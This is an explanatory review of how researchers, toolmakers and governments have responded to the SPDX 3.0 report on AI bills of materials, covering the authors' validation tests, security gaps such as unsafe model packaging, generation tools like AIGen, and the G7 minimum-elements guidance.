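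## How practitioners, researchers and toolmakers have responded

When SPDX announced the report in November 2024, it said that gaps in developers' knowledge and the complexity of AI systems had slowed the adoption of AI BOMs. By late 2026, several companies and research groups had built software for AI BOMs and governments had published guidance on what the records should contain, but hardly anyone had commented on the report itself.

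The report is also available as a preprint and in a Japanese translation, *SPDX 3.0を用いたAI部品表 (AI BOM) の実装*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Greater AI Supply Chain Transparency as GenAI Adoption Surges* mentions the report as an example of work on AI BOMs but doesn't assess it. Two research teams that worked with SPDX 3.0, one at Johns Hopkins University and one mainly at the University of Sannio in Italy, cite the preprint as background but don't check its tables or worked examples. Most of the evidence therefore concerns SPDX 3.0 or AI BOMs in general and gives little basis for judging the report as a guide.

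### The authors' own tests

The most detailed evidence comes from Rajbahadur and colleagues, who tested the format in three ways besides comparing it with laws and standards.

For one test, the researchers took six uses for AI BOMs from the SBOM for AI Tiger Team, a working group that CISA convened. These uses include checking legal compliance, responding to security incidents and managing the risks of other companies' models. The uses were too general to compare with individual SPDX fields, so the researchers extracted 46 specific requirements from eight studies and technical reports on similar problems. One requirement was to record a dataset's original sources and any restrictions on redistributing it. They found at least one SPDX field for each of the 46 requirements.

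As in the legal mapping, a requirement counted as covered if a field could hold the information, so the perfect score has the same limits. The test also wasn't very independent, because Rajbahadur was the lead author of one of the eight studies and checked the mapping. The researchers presented the results to 12 people from the Tiger Team and four from SPDX's AI group, who broadly approved but said they would need more time to check every line.

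The interviews are more convincing because the researchers didn't show participants the proposed fields. Between 2022 and mid-2023, the researchers asked ten people from outside the working group how they traced AI systems and what they would expect from an AI BOM. Everything the participants suggested had a counterpart in SPDX 3.0, except for configuration and deployment details, which the group had deferred. For example, a lead data scientist wanted to know a model's licence, its training data, the demographic groups in that data, its biases, and how its developers had measured its accuracy. An engineer at a startup said the company usually put off documentation and then lost time explaining its work anyway.

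Some of the matches are loose, though. The researchers counted SPDX's energy fields and a field for the sensors used to collect a dataset as hardware information, but a customer couldn't learn from either what chips a model needs. They counted knownBias as covering a model's biases, although it belongs to the dataset record. They didn't interview any lawyers or regulators, even though the report is partly for them.

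The third test took place at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. A team of security architects, data scientists and developers compared SPDX's fields with the checklists the company's developers already had to complete, and found that they covered every item. The team could also extract 60% of a model card's fields from an AI BOM. For models from other suppliers, web scraping and online services such as Hugging Face's could fill in 40% of the AI BOM automatically.

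These figures suggest that a company could save some work, but people would still have to write much of both documents. The value of the 40% depends on which fields it includes, and the paper doesn't list them. Names, versions and download links are easy to copy from a web page, but a customer could find those without an AI BOM. The paper also doesn't report how many models the team tried or how often the automatic entries were correct.

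Rajbahadur and colleagues thank Helen Oakley and Rhea Michael Anthony for this study. Infosecurity Magazine names Oakley as a co-founder of the CISA group, so the study was somewhat independent of the people who wrote the standard, but not of the wider campaign for AI BOMs.

The authors conclude from their experience that people will adopt the format more readily if software can collect or infer the information. They plan to design the next version so that tools can extract the main fields directly from the systems developers use to build models.

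### Security evidence that the formats leave out

Before the report came out, *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), from the security firm Trail of Bits, called AI BOMs a natural extension of existing practice but argued that the concept needed changes to account for the unique features of AI systems.

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed criticism in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, based on their own trials at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They designed an AI BOM with ten categories of information, tried it on the laboratory's internal AI platform, and completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the answers relied on statements by the model's publisher that the researchers couldn't verify, and filling in records by hand was too slow for large numbers of models. Even with a complete record, they couldn't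 tell whether a model was secure. They weren't using SPDX at this stage, but an SPDX record would have much the same problems, because most of its AI fields also depend on what the supplier chooses to write.

The researchers therefore built the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which tests a model's files and records the results in 41 fields. They compared these fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. SPDX matched well on a model's identity and evaluation results, while CycloneDX matched little beyond identity. Neither format had dedicated fields for three kinds of security evidence:

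- Packaging. Some file formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can run hidden code when somebody loads a model. AIRS records which formats it allows and which files it has blocked.
- Changes to the model's structure. Developers often attach adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour, or store the weights at lower precision to save memory. AIRS lists these changes and takes checksums of the adapters.
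- Tests on the running model. These look for problems such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

The packaging gap is probably the most serious for an ordinary customer. A supplier could enter a model's correct name, version and licence in SPDX while the model file contained malicious code, and a customer who relied on the record would run that code.

In a trial with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the AIRS framework blocked a file in an unsafe format and rejected another in which the researchers had altered a single byte. Its test for contaminated data was much weaker, scoring about 0.65 with 30 samples on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers recommend using such tests to decide what to investigate, rather than to approve a model. SPDX could reasonably add fields for packaging now and wait for better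 methods before standardising the results of tests on running models.

The comparison is also too harsh on SPDX in giving it no credit for recording a checksum for each of a model's files. SPDX has an optional field for this, although it is fair to object that many suppliers may leave it out.

### Tools, competing formats and SPDX 3.1

If people won't fill in long records by hand, the format's success depends heavily on software. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) write that few tools can automatically generate AI BOMs in SPDX 3.0, and they present one of their own. AIGen takes settings and test results from MLflow, a platform for logging training runs, and collects other details from GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face. For SPDX fields that call for a written description, a language model can draft one from the project's code and documentation.

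The researchers tried AIGen on eight open-source projects. They rated 59% of the 124 fields it produced as perfect and another 32% as good, meaning that only minor details were missing. AIGen did best on information it could copy directly, such as hyperparameters and metrics. It did worst on written descriptions, where the language model occasionally invented details. The limitations field was particularly difficult because the code and documentation often lacked the necessary information.

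This is a promising result under favourable conditions. The researchers themselves added MLflow to the projects, which gave AIGen well-organised data to collect, and they also did the rating. The test covers about 16 fields per project, which is only part of the format. They used a small language model that can run on a company's own computers, which keeps proprietary code private. A larger model would probably write better descriptions, but no model can reliably report a limitation that the developers never looked for.

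AIGen also enters NoAssertion when it can't determine a licence, and it logs missing required fields without stopping. A company would therefore need someone to review each record before sending it to a customer. Pepe and colleagues plan to test the tool with an industrial partner.

Commercial products have begun to support the format too. Garrett's *From SBOMs to AI BOMs* announces support for SPDX 3.0 in Sonatype's SBOM Manager, and Mend's *The AI Bill of Materials Report* explains how to export AI BOMs in SPDX 3.0.1 or CycloneDX 1.7.

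Supporting SPDX 3 can take a lot of work. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Josh Bressers of the software company Anchore said that users of Syft, an open-source scanner, had been asking for it. Syft's developers use the programming language Go, for which SPDX had no suitable library, so they wrote a large part of one. AIGen's developers had an easier start because they could use SPDX's official Java library.

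Companies can also choose CycloneDX, which Rajbahadur and colleagues call a credible alternative. Pepe and colleagues report that it can document training parameters, ethical considerations and the origins of data, and they describe ALOHA, a research tool that generates CycloneDX records for models on Hugging Face. Nathanson and colleagues give a much less favourable picture of CycloneDX, probably because they compared it with their own list of mainly security fields. Their result is a good reason to use SPDX for AIRS data, but it isn't a general ranking of the two formats.

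Nobody seems to have published a count of AI BOMs in each format, so it's hard to say which is used more. A company without a strong preference should probably choose the format its SBOM tools already handle best, since the main advantage of an AI BOM is connecting the model to the rest of the software.

Toolmakers will also have to deal with SPDX 3.1, whose AI and Dataset profiles Rajbahadur and colleagues were still updating in February 2026. They plan to add fields for the identity and capabilities of AI agents, and to link datasets to prompts and to the material a system retrieves when it answers a question. They have also proposed the configuration and deployment fields that interview participants asked for. These additions would make the format more useful for current AI systems, but toolmakers who only recently added support for 3.0 would have more information to collect.

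### Government guidance and the dispute over a minimum

Governments first endorsed the idea of AI BOMs and have since listed what one should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it in May with 50 "minimum elements" in seven clusters, covering the record itself, the AI system, its models, datasets and infrastructure, and its security and performance. The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in its briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act.

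The guidance doesn't require a particular format, and its short reference list omits the Linux Foundation report. Its priorities also differ from SPDX's, as one would expect from cybersecurity agencies. Its list of elements includes security controls, known vulnerabilities and a checksum for each model, but has no separate element for energy use or bias, while SPDX has separate fields for both. The agencies considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which SPDX records, but decided against it, noting that jurisdictions may address the subject differently.

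A supplier can conform to SPDX and still fall well short of the G7 list, which has 13 elements for models. SPDX's required fields and links clearly provide four of them (name, version, date and licence) and arguably two more (identifier and producer). The supplier would have to use optional parts of SPDX for the other seven, including the checksum and details of the model's training.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that the G7 list isn't really a minimum, because a list with no mandatory elements can't act as a baseline. Allan Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs, first at the Commerce Department and then at CISA. He and Leiserson also argue that some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that companies will interpret them differently, and that the agencies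 drew up the list without the broad participation from industry and open-source developers that had helped SBOMs succeed.

Friedman and Leiserson don't mention the Linux Foundation report in their memo, but they credit both SPDX and CycloneDX with significant progress. They think the main obstacle is that nobody has agreed on what every AI BOM must include. Until that is settled, customers won't know what to ask for and toolmakers won't know what to build.

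The memo's model legislation lists 21 fields as a starting point for officials to consider. Most have an equivalent in SPDX 3.0. Friedman and Leiserson treat checksums and a model's lineage as basic information, but a conforming SPDX record can omit both. They expect many large AI companies to withhold the origins of their training data as a trade secret. They would still keep the field and require suppliers to state that the information is missing, hoping this would pressure them to disclose more.

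The SPDX group puts adoption first, but Friedman is more concerned that everyone should record the same things in the same way. On Open Source Security, he warned that new features are hard to use if suppliers implement them differently, and repeated a joke that some of the data in AI BOMs is "metadata poetry". He accepted that language models might interpret such data, but thought relying on them was risky because they may read the same text differently each time. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, since a government or an industry group could require some of SPDX's optional fields without changing the format.

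Companies also need a process for producing and checking the records. OpenChain's *AI SBOM Compliance Management Guide* sets out the main requirements for such a process, so that companies exchanging AI products have a basis for trusting each other's records. The guide is still a draft, and OpenChain expects to change it substantially.

Even with clear guidance, suppliers may not cooperate unless their customers insist. In RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), an interview sponsored by a company Friedman advises, he said that after a decade or more of discussion, ordinary SBOMs are now widely recognized and have a fairly healthy range of tools. But Bressers described an aircraft manufacturer that was struggling to get SBOMs from its suppliers, apparently because their contracts didn't require them.

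Friedman and Leiserson want governments to first require contractors to keep an internal inventory of the models, datasets and software in their AI systems, and later require full AI BOMs. Their model legislation would give officials 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to update the procurement rules. If a legislature passed it at the end of 2026, the requirement might not reach contracts until the end of 2028.
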